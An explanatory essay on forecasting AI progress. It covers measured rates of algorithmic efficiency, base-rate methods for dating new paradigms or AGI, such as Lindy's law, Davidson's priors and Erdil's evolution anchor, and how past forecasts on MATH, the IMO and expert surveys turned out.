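The gain rises 25-fold in ten years, or 38% a year. A researcher who compares each year's best model with the old method will report a decade of steady algorithmic progress, although nobody has invented anything since year 0. The same researcher would report no progress if the baseline were the new method. Gundlach and colleagues find the same effect with real designs. They consider a series of ever larger models that use *mixture of experts*, a technique in which only part of the network processes each word. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

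In the example, if developers stop enlarging their runs in year 5, the gain stays at 10 times. A forecaster who multiplied growth in compute by a separate, fixed rate of algorithmic progress would be right for five years and then wrong about both compute and algorithmic progress. A laboratory limited to runs of 10^18 FLOP never gets a gain of more than 2 times. It might not notice that the method is special, since other refinements help nearly as much at that size.

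If most past gains came from scaling up a few good ideas, a shortage of chips or electricity would slow algorithmic progress too. That would affect any estimate that treats better algorithms as a substitute for more compute.

### Why do published rates run from 3 to 60?

Recent estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency differ by a factor of twenty. The last column of the table shows how long a thousandfold gain would take at each rate.

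| Estimate | Gain per year | What it covers | Years for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | 1.7 times | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 13 |
| Study led by Ho, 2024 | 3 times | Initial training of language models, 2012–2023 | 6.3 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times (range 1 to 50) | Language models at the frontier of capability | 3.9 |
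| MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) | 16 to 60 times | Cheapest models at each level of capability, 2023–2025 | 1.7 to 2.5 |

For the 6-times estimate, Ho and colleagues used scores on 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single capability scale. They assume that capability equals k × ln(compute) + b, where k measures how much capability rises with compute and b measures the quality of the algorithms. They estimate k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average k is 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

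Most of the uncertainty comes from k. If extra compute adds little capability, better algorithms must account for more of the improvement. Estimating k from the Llama 2 models gives a 4-fold saving in compute each year, while the Llama 3.1 models give a 20-fold saving. The formula also assumes that k stays the same as algorithms improve, so that a better algorithm helps as much in a small run as in a large one. The comparison of LSTMs and transformers suggests that this is false, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the data to test it.

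The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimated how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls. For each level, it tracked the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median rate of decline across levels is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average, using weights the author chose by judgment, is 60-fold. For the year ahead, MIRI's best guess is 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 200-fold.

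This is *catch-up* progress, and it is faster partly because followers can learn from leaders. In *distillation*, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of a larger model called BERT while using 3% of its training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability, but it doesn't give developers a way to surpass the best model they can learn from. A high catch-up rate therefore helps predict how soon a small company could copy a frontier model, but it is much less useful for predicting when anyone will build general AI. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models for a similar reason.

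The figures also cover different stages of training, since the 2024 study counts only the initial training on text, while MIRI includes later training, which has improved a great deal since 2023. A commenter on MIRI's post objected that developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is. The 2024 study treats all developers as having equally good algorithms at any given time, and Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could give a much lower rate.

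Better training data may account for a large part of what researchers call algorithmic progress. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, yet the two designs are not very different. Epoch AI thinks cleaner text, text written by other models, and the effects of scale explain much of the gain. Its best guess for the overall rate is still tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times.

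Some estimates do agree. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources whose rates correspond to halving times of 6 to 8 months. But one is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and another is based on the falling price of open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Neither measures the same thing as the 2024 study, so their agreement with it may be a coincidence.

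### Which breakthroughs does the trend already include?

A measured rate of progress includes the effects of breakthroughs made during the period studied. The transformer appeared midway through the period the 2024 study covers. A forecaster who extends the study's threefold rate for another decade is therefore assuming that a comparable advance will occur, or that developers will get similar gains by scaling up existing methods. Adding a separate chance of a transformer-sized advance would count it twice.

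The trend can also hold through smaller surprises. In 2021, Yudkowsky used mixture of experts as an example of a technique that might mature, although he didn't expect it to. It did, and DeepSeek-V3 uses it, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate its gain at no more than about 2 times. The reasoning models of late 2024, which rely on test-time compute, were a bigger change. Epoch AI cites an estimate that, on some benchmarks, the early ones improved performance about as much as using 10 times the training compute would have. Even so, when Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to capabilities up to September 2024, it only slightly underestimated capabilities over the following year.

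A steady rate predicts average progress more reliably than it predicts the dates of breakthroughs. If two changes produced most of the gain in 11 years, a smooth rate overestimates progress in the years without a big change and underestimates it when one arrives. Two events are also a small sample for predicting the next decade.

The trend can't include a method that makes possible something existing methods couldn't do at any scale. If the compute requirement is infinite, dividing it by three every year leaves it infinite. Cotra recognised this, and her rate covers only steady improvement. In the passage that *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reprints, she separates steady improvement from "breakthrough" progress, which would take the training of a transformative model from "impossible" to "broadly feasible".

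The choice of tasks makes this gap easy to overlook. Hernandez and Brown note that all their measurements came from tasks that had attracted heavy investment and on which everyone agreed AI had made great progress. They thought the same techniques might bring only small gains on other tasks, such as certain kinds of reasoning. A problem on which every known method had stalled would not have appeared in their data, because no later method would have reached the target with less compute.

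## How can anyone estimate when an unknown method will arrive?

We can't use a trend in efficiency to predict when someone will find a method that does something no existing method could do at any scale. The philosopher Karl Popper gave a reason to think we can't predict this any other way either. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that nobody can predict future discoveries by scientific means, because anyone who could predict tomorrow's knowledge would already have it today. Since knowledge strongly influences history, he concluded that nobody can predict the course of history either.

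Alasdair MacIntyre, another philosopher, illustrated the argument with a conversation in the Stone Age. Somebody predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. A friend asks what a wheel is, and the forecaster describes the rim, the spokes and the hub. The forecaster has now invented the wheel, because predicting an invention in detail amounts to making it.

This argument is strong when applied to what an invention will be, but it doesn't apply to when it will arrive. MacIntyre's forecaster could have predicted that someone would find an easier way to move heavy loads within ten years, without inventing anything. Richard Guy also gave a result and a date in his guess about 80-digit numbers without naming an algorithm. An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. But the insurer has records of thousands of fires, while a forecaster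 of new paradigms has a handful of past cases and has to decide which of them count.

### Counting the years since the last paradigm

The simplest estimate uses only the time that has already passed. According to the *duration rule*, also known as Lindy's law, if T years have gone by without a new paradigm, the chance that one arrives within the next x years is

P = x ÷ (x + T)

The rule assumes we are asking at a random moment in the wait. The share of the wait already over is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. After T years of waiting, the wait will end within x more years if that share is at least T ÷ (T + x), and the chance of this is x ÷ (T + x). The median remaining wait is therefore T years.

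The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reasoned this way in 1969 about the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He gave it an even chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later.

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander applies the rule to AI in response to people who conclude that AGI must be far away because they think large language models can never become AGI. The transformer appeared nine years earlier, in 2017, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a 25% chance of an advance as large as deep learning within about five years. He therefore argues that even someone who thinks AGI needs such an advance should take seriously the possibility that it arrives by the early 2030s.

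The answer depends heavily on where the count starts. Alexander's landmarks also include the multi-layer perceptron (an early layered neural network), which he dates to 1967, and test-time compute, which he dates to 2024.

| Count starts from | Years elapsed by 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 531 years |
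| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 144 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 81 years |
| Test-time compute, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 18 years |

Choosing a row means deciding how big the missing advance is, which is what people disagree about. The list may also be biased. The gap between landmarks shrinks from 43 years to two, which could be because progress has sped up, or because recent advances look larger now than they will in 2050 and people have forgotten older ones of the same size.

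The rule can be badly wrong in any particular year. In 1970, it would have given a median date of 1973 for the next landmark after the one in 1967, but that landmark didn't come until 2010. The median would have been too early until about 1988 and too late after that. It was therefore wrong in each direction for about half the gap, but that follows from the formula and doesn't show any insight into neural networks.

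People don't ask the question at random moments, either. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* points out that far more people are interested in the timing of AI now than in the past. If their number grows exponentially until AGI arrives, half of everyone who ever asks will do so during the last doubling, which suggests a much shorter wait. The same reasoning would have wrongly suggested a short wait in 1970. The commenter could reply that few people were asking then, but the argument still assumes that interest will keep growing until AGI arrives.

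Even a correct date for the next paradigm wouldn't be enough to date AGI, which might need a later one. There could also be a delay between inventing a method and getting the most out of it. Alexander thinks this delay would be short, because developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and they now have the computers. This seems right for a method that runs well on existing chips and learns from existing data, but a new method might do neither.

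### Starting from how hard the problem looked

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, adds something the duration rule lacks, a way to allow for a problem that looked very hard from the start. He defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He then asks what someone should believe about its arrival if they know only how much effort has gone into AI research and that it hasn't yet produced AGI. The result is an any-method estimate, because it makes no assumption about how researchers will succeed.

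Davidson begins with a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. After n failed trials, the rule gives the next one a 1 ÷ (n + 2) chance of success. If each year since 1956 counts as a trial, there were 64 failures by the end of 2020. The rule then gives AGI a 1 in 66 chance of arriving in the following year and a 20% chance of arriving by 2036.

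The trouble is that Laplace's rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten. Davidson therefore replaces the 50% with a lower *first-trial probability*, 1/N. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is 1 ÷ (N + n), and the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

P = m ÷ (N + n + m − 1)

With his central value of 1/300, the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 is 16 ÷ 379, or about 4%. This is the duration rule with N − 1 extra years on the clock. In effect, Davidson treats AI research as if it had already failed for 299 years before it began. The 64 real failures hardly matter by comparison, since they reduce the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. (A further setting controls how strongly failures count, but within the range he prefers it changes the 4% by less than one percentage point.)

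The result depends almost entirely on the 1/300, which Davidson chooses by looking at four groups of comparable cases. He thinks the most relevant group is ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. His 11 successful examples from this group took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, he lowers the chance of success to 25% in a century, which corresponds to 1/300. The other groups suggest limits of 1/100 or 1/130 and an estimate of 1/170. He calls all of these arguments fairly weak and accepts anything from 1/1000 to 1/100.

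The estimate also depends on the unit of effort. Davidson can count each 1% increase in the total number of years researchers have spent on AI, instead of counting calendar years. He assumes this total grows by about 11% a year, whereas American research as a whole grew by 4.3%. Each year of AI research therefore counts as about two and a half ordinary years. The 64 years before 2020 become 159, and the 16 years after it become 40. The chance by 2036 is then 40 ÷ (299 + 159 + 40), or 8%.

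Davidson can also count each 1% increase in the compute used for the largest training run as a trial. Starting from what one dollar would buy in 1956, this compute had grown by nearly 18 orders of magnitude by 2020, and he expected between three and six more by 2036. Those 16 years would contain an unusually large share of all the trials since 1956.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
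|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

These are the chances of AGI by 2036, as seen from the end of 2020. Part of the 15% comes from giving half the weight to a late start, on the view that earlier failures reveal little because computers were too weak. Davidson's overall estimate, which combines the three kinds of trial and gives a 10% weight to AGI being impossible, is 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

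The framework deliberately ignores how close AI systems are to AGI. In the calendar-year version, the six years after 2020 count as six more failures, and the chance of AGI between 2026 and 2036 is 10 ÷ 379, a little under 3%. Someone who watched AI systems improve over those years would probably not have become more pessimistic. Davidson intended the result as a starting point, to be combined with evidence such as this improvement.

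A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* calls the method useless, because no clear event counts as the "first trial" and so it has no sensible probability. Davidson's answer to the first part is that the trials needn't be real, since the formula can be read as a probability distribution over the total effort that AGI will take. He also tested models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These gave much lower chances in the early decades, but later agreed with the simpler version to within a factor of two. Neither point makes the first-trial probability of 1/300 easier to justify.

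### How many insights are missing?

The Median Group, a small research organisation, forecasts AGI by counting discoveries. Its model assumes that AGI requires a certain number of insights, some of which researchers have already found. According to Epoch AI's review of AI forecasts, the group listed past discoveries that it judged at least as significant as the LSTM, fitted a straight line to their number since 1945, and extended the line.

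The total is unknown, so the model needs a probability distribution for it. One option is a Pareto distribution, in which very large totals remain possible. If researchers have found s insights and find r more each year, the chance that they complete the set within x years is

P = 1 − (s ÷ (s + rx))^α

A smaller α means a greater chance that most of the insights are still missing. If α is 1 and insights have arrived steadily for T years, this formula also reduces to the duration rule.

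The version that Epoch AI reviewed gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median after the year 3000. Setting α to one quarter and counting 75 years of steady discovery up to 2020 gives similar chances of 3%, 8% and 17%. An α of one quarter implies an even chance that AGI needs more than 16 times as many insights as people have found so far. The low probabilities come almost entirely from that assumption, which can't be tested against the list of past discoveries. Knowing what share of the insights is missing would require a complete list of them, and Popper said nobody can have that knowledge in advance.

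Treating insights as equal is also doubtful. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the efficiency gains in language models to a single change, the transformer, so one further insight might be worth dozens of ordinary ones. Discoveries could also fall behind the straight line if the easy ones come first, or get ahead of it if the field grows. When Epoch AI's staff weighted five forecasting models by how much they trusted each, they gave this one 3% of the total and Davidson's 28%.

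### How long mathematical conjectures stay open

Forecasters can also measure how quickly people solved a large group of old problems. The best data come from mathematics. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* reports a study in which AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014 and checked in 2020 which ones mathematicians had settled. The study used a standard method for incomplete waiting times, which counts an unsolved conjecture as having lasted at least until the present, because leaving out the unsolved ones would have made the waits look too short.

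The share of conjectures still open falls by half every 117 years, so an open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year, or 6% per decade. The 1/170 figure among Davidson's groups comes from this rate.

The curve is close to exponential, so a conjecture that has been open for three centuries is about as likely to be solved next year as one posed last month. Under the duration rule, the older conjecture would have a far longer remaining wait. The rule's central feature therefore doesn't appear in the one field with reasonable data, although sampling biases could be hiding it. People may remember an old conjecture mainly because somebody solved it, and a hard conjecture may become famous because nobody has. The data for the longest waits are also thin.

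Davidson considers conjectures the least informative of his four groups, since proving one isn't much like building AGI. The comparison is better for a theoretical obstacle within AI research, such as a learning algorithm when researchers know what it must do but not how to write it.

### The brain as proof that a method exists

None of these methods uses facts about intelligence. Ege Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, treats the human brain as a proof of concept, as Cotra did. He thinks that for most tasks, developers can already supply as much computation and data as a brain uses while a person grows up, but they lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

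Evolution found one, and Erdil puts an upper limit of 10^45 operations on the useful computation in that search. AI developers had so far used somewhere between 10^26 and 10^30. He assumes that the amount needed to find the algorithm is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between what developers have used and the limit. If their total grows by a factor of g, the chance of success is

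P = log₁₀ g ÷ (45 − log₁₀ C)

where C is the computation used so far. He expected a thousandfold increase by 2030. With C at 10^30, this gives 3 ÷ 15, or 20%. He halves it because the model may be wrong, which leaves a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks the true figure is higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

If the first thousandfold increase doesn't produce the algorithm, the next one's chance of doing so rises to 25%, because less of the range is left. Under the duration rule, each year of failure instead makes success in the next year less likely. The two estimates differ because Erdil believes he knows where the search must end, and Davidson notes that his own framework can't represent such a belief.

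The end point is therefore crucial, and it has the same weaknesses as Cotra's evolution anchor, which leaves out the animals' environment and the possibility that evolution was lucky. The computation used so far also may not count as a search. Developers used much of it to train larger versions of existing designs, which may have revealed little about other algorithms. If only a small part of the computation is used to explore new ideas, a thousandfold increase covers less of the search than the formula suggests.

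### What could speed up or slow down the rate?

A past rate is useful only if conditions stay similar. In the earlier example, new methods arrived at a rate of 0.03 a year and the median wait was 23 years. That median would fall to 14 years if the rate doubled after five years, and rise to about 41 if the rate halved instead.

Progress may slow because researchers find the easy ideas first. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, found that doubling the number of components on a computer chip at the usual pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Other industries showed a similar pattern.

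Growth in the number of researchers can make up for this. In the Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander argues that the two effects usually cancel out, so advances arrive at roughly even intervals. Since AI research has been growing unusually fast, he expects new paradigms to arrive sooner than the duration rule implies.

Davidson's argument depends on the growth continuing. In his researcher-year version, each 1% increase in total effort has the same chance of success, so steady 11% growth gives a steady chance per year. If the number of researchers stayed constant instead, the total would still grow, but by a smaller percentage each year. After ten years, the yearly increase would fall to about 5%, and the yearly chance of a breakthrough would have roughly halved.

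AI systems that do research could supply the missing effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when this would accelerate progress without more human researchers or computing power. Better algorithms change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they also make AI systems better at finding it. If a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the pace of improvement by more than 1% through these two effects combined, progress speeds up by itself. If it raises the pace by less, growth gradually slows unless people add more resources.

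For example, the direct effect might be 0.4% and the effect through more capable AI 0.3%. AI is clearly helping, but the total of 0.7% is below the 1% needed for self-sustaining acceleration. The effect through more capable AI would have to double for the total to reach 1%.

Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale of AI capability, to estimate the threshold at which AI progress would sustain its own acceleration. They estimate that each one-point increase on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on how much faster engineers say they work with AI, they roughly estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since the first coding agents, and they think it has been rising. They warn that both the data and the model are very uncertain. The effect could still be large below the threshold, since a ten-point increase at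 a constant 9% per point would make research about 2.4 times as productive.

Breakthroughs would not necessarily come 2.4 times as often. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI systems might become very good at some kinds of optimisation without helping with every kind of algorithmic improvement. People might still have to choose which questions are worth pursuing, and experiments would still need computers, however quickly AI systems proposed them. If AI mostly speeds up small refinements, research could become much more productive without the next paradigm arriving much sooner.

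### Have AI systems found anything new?

Mathematics offers a test because a computer can check a proof that no human has seen. Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems. In August 2026, the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 that he considered especially difficult and interesting. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) turned them into a benchmark because earlier successes by AI did not amount to a systematic study. Each AI model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and must write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step.

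According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), four of the first five models solved none of the Erdős problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, one with a counterexample that cost $218 and the other with a proof that cost $247. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, it solved five for a total of more than $220,000. Writing proofs in Lean makes the test harder. An earlier AI proof of another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

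Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. At the historical rate of 1 in 170 per year, 68 conjectures would produce about 0.1 solutions in three months. The two sets of problems aren't strictly comparable, and AI companies had put a great deal of effort into Erdős problems. Even so, a rate based on centuries of human work was a very poor guide once AI systems were used on the problems.

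It is harder to say whether these systems can invent a new approach. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars per problem, including two that had been open for 56 years. The Russian news report *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026) notes, however, that it succeeded mainly in areas with a large library of Lean proofs, where it could split the reasoning into smaller tasks. It could not solve problems that needed extensive new theory.

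On 26 October OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. If the disproof is correct, an AI system has removed a supposed barrier to methods that nobody has yet found. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the disproof for experts to study but kept back a 1,147-page proof about the Yang-Mills problem in physics. Outsiders found that the Lean code for its earlier Navier-Stokes proof didn't match the accompanying paper, although the code probably contains a valid solution. Other researchers can't easily build on results they don't understand, even true ones.

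A search for a new AI paradigm would also lack some advantages of these Erdős problems. Each problem is stated exactly, and software can reject a wrong answer with little compute. Nobody knows precisely what the next paradigm must do, and testing a candidate may take a large training run.

### Can any of these rates be trusted?

A sceptic can accept all the arithmetic and still reject the forecasts, on the grounds that basic discoveries differ too much from one another for past ones to give a meaningful rate for the next. A missing breakthrough might come in 2032, 2072 or 2132, and nothing in the historical record shows that anyone can tell in advance which it will be.

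The spread of the results supports the sceptic. The table applies the formulas to the ten years from 2026.

| Method | Event | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Duration rule, counting from 2024 | An advance as big as test-time compute | 83% |
| Duration rule, counting from 2017 | An advance as big as the transformer | 53% |
| Duration rule, counting from 1956 | AGI | 13% |
| Davidson's central case, in calendar years | AGI | 3% |
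| Insights model with α at one quarter | AGI | 3% |
| Conjecture data | A solution to one notable conjecture | 6% |

Some of the spread comes from differences between the events. But the third and fourth rows both concern AGI and use the same 70 years of failure, and one result is still nearly five times the other. The whole difference comes from Davidson's first-trial probability, which he chose partly by judgment. An insurer would discover an error this large within a year or two, but nobody can check the rate for AGI against repeated events, because AGI will arrive at most once.

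If nobody can forecast discoveries, as the sceptic argues, then nobody has grounds for saying that the next one is decades away either. Davidson finds that, within his framework, a forecaster can put the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% only if they would have expected in 1956 that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. If the chance per year is constant, a 0.1% chance within ten years means a median wait of about 7,000 years. To defend a probability that low, a forecaster would need specific evidence about what AI research still lacks and why it will be so hard to find.

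## How have AI forecasts based on existing techniques turned out?

Many forecasts about narrower AI abilities have reached their target dates, although nobody can check a forecast of general AI yet. One of the clearest cases involves MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues published the problems in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) and tested the language models of the day on them. The best model got 6.9% right. A university student who disliked mathematics got 8 out of 20, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) got 18.

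Larger models did slightly better than smaller ones. Hendrycks and colleagues calculated that if this trend continued, a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40%. Since nobody could build a model that large, they concluded that large gains at a practical cost would require "new algorithmic advancements". Fifteen months later, Google's Minerva scored 50.3% with 540 billion parameters, as Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) report in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*.

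### From 1.5 percentage points to 10^35 parameters

The published scores are enough to reproduce the extrapolation. GPT-2 scored 5.4% with 0.1 billion parameters and 6.9% with 1.5 billion. That 15-fold increase in size added 1.5 points, or about 1.28 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, gaining the 33.1 points needed to reach 40% would take about 26 more tenfold increases, or roughly 10^35 parameters.

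Small changes in the scores would have changed the estimate greatly. If the larger model had solved another 25 of the 5,000 test problems, it would have scored 7.4%, and the same method would have given about 2 × 10^28 parameters, several million times fewer than the original estimate. A line fitted to all four sizes of GPT-2 in the study gives more than 10^36 parameters.

The calculation also assumes that every tenfold increase adds the same number of points. This is doubtful for mathematics, because a model that can't do arithmetic reliably will fail almost every problem, and once it can, many problems may become solvable at about the same time.

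The study's own results hinted that increasing model size was not the only way to improve performance. Hendrycks and colleagues had built a collection of over five million practice problems. After training on these, the 0.1-billion-parameter model did about as well as a model 130 times larger that had not been trained on them.

### Where Minerva's 50% came from

Google built Minerva by further training PaLM, a general-purpose language model, on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. Ordinary processing often strips equations out of web pages, so the team wrote software that kept them. After seeing four worked examples, Minerva wrote many step-by-step solutions to each problem, and the team took the most common final answer. This works because correct solutions agree, while wrong ones tend to give many different answers.

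| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one answer | Minerva, most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The mathematical training added about 25 points to the largest model's score. Taking the most common of 64 answers added another 17 but required 64 times as much computation per problem. The smaller models used 256 answers.

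In the PaLM column, a tenfold increase in size added only about 4 points. It added about 11 points with the mathematical training and about 14 with repeated answers. The techniques therefore increased the effect of size, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit between size and the techniques. The 62-billion-parameter model also passed 40%, so the extrapolation had overestimated the size needed by a factor of more than a trillion trillion.

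The contribution of step-by-step reasoning is harder to measure, because both PaLM and Minerva used it. When Hendrycks and colleagues had GPT-2 write a full solution before answering in 2021, its score fell from 6.9% to 5.3%, probably because an early mistake made the later steps wrong too. A forecaster who relied on that result would have ruled out a technique that became standard a year later.

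Lewkowycz and colleagues also checked whether Minerva had memorised the answers. They searched the mathematical web pages it was trained on for 100 problems that the mid-sized model had solved with high agreement, and found none of them. Changing the wording or the numbers in 20 problems caused no clear drop in accuracy. However, about 8% of the mid-sized model's correct answers relied on faulty or incomplete reasoning, rising to 30% for the hardest problems.

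Hendrycks and colleagues were right that enlarging the model would not be enough. Even if we extrapolate from the PaLM column instead of the GPT-2 scores, reaching 40% would take about 3 × 10^19 parameters. Whether they were right about needing new algorithms depends on what counts as new. Minerva used forms of step-by-step prompting and majority voting that researchers did not publish until 2022, so someone could call these the advances that Hendrycks and colleagues had asked for. But Lewkowycz and colleagues describe their main novelty as a dataset, and Minerva was still a transformer that learned by predicting text, so "refinement" seems the better word. Either way, anyone who took "needs new algorithms" to mean "a long way off" was wrong.

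### Steinhardt's forecasting contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of the MATH study, paid for forecasts of the best score on the same benchmark on 30 June of each of the next four years. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted 12.7% for 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that they expected so much progress.

A smooth forecast can be too high right up to a jump and much too low afterwards. The first forecast, 12.7%, fell due on 30 June 2022. The day before, it would have looked too optimistic, because the best published score was 6.9%. Minerva's score of 50.3% came out on the due date, and *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes it as far out in the tail of what the forecasters had considered possible.

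Hypermind's software limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, but this doesn't explain the miss. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, whose software had no such limit. Their forecast was for 2026, but the score reached 50.3%, around the 75th percentile of their range, four years earlier.

The forecasters underestimated progress on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. They expected a score of 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. But they slightly overestimated progress on recognising images altered to fool the model.

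Forecasts based on existing techniques were more accurate on MATH in the second year, when Minerva's score was public. The best score in June 2023 was 69.6%, from a version of GPT-4 with extra mathematical training. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that this score was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, so he had slightly overestimated progress. He had listed possible improvements and guessed how much each would add. Most of them happened, but he had overlooked that larger models are usually trained on more text too.

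A version of GPT-4 that could run computer code soon reached 84.3%, but the contest's rules excluded it. A program with a calculator can solve some competition problems by trying a thousand possible answers. Forecasters had to account for the rules about permitted methods, because those rules determined which results counted.

### A gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 experts and 80 *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions on general questions. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the 38 questions that have been settled. One was when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and AI experts had given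 8.6%.

The best AI results at the International Mathematical Olympiad came from different methods in 2024 and 2025. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached silver-medal level with specialised systems, one of which wrote its proofs in Lean. In 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold with language models that reasoned in ordinary English and solved five of the six problems. A forecaster who had considered only formal proof would have missed the method that reached gold, although formal proof was also improving quickly.

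The tournament also asked about MATH, MMLU and a reading test called QuALITY. Across these and the IMO, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, while experts gave them 24.6%. These four misses are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than four independent misses would be, because better language models would raise all four results together.

General pessimism about technology is an unlikely explanation, because the same forecasters expected too much from climate technology. Superforecasters predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

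Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit such rules. The extrapolation to 10^35 parameters also extended a current trend, so this result is a poor reason to trust the trend rule when researchers are trying many new techniques.

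### Are experts always too cautious?

Surveys of AI researchers have had more mixed results. In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 of them when AI would reach 32 milestones. Alexander graded the answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* in 2023 and found that the researchers had predicted six milestones too early and six too late. They had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, which he judged exactly right.

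Grace surveyed researchers again in the summer of 2022. This time nine milestones came sooner than the median forecast and none came later. Some had already happened when the researchers answered. Alexander's judges decided that ChatGPT met another five within three months of the survey, though the researchers had expected those to take between four and ten years.

Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a wait that sounded reasonable for the problem's difficulty, which would make the 2016 survey's accuracy partly luck. The medium-difficulty milestones sounded five to ten years away in 2016, which was correct, but they still sounded that far away in 2022, when they were almost finished. Between the two surveys, the median milestone's date moved back by three years, half the time that had passed.

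Forecasts over a single year have recently done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, against a result of 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the median was 60%, against a result of 72.6%. The survey underestimated progress on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, by 20 percentage points. A year leaves little time for an unknown method to appear and spread, so known techniques are a better guide. Even so, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that the writer's own January forecast about software tasks already seemed too conservative by early March.

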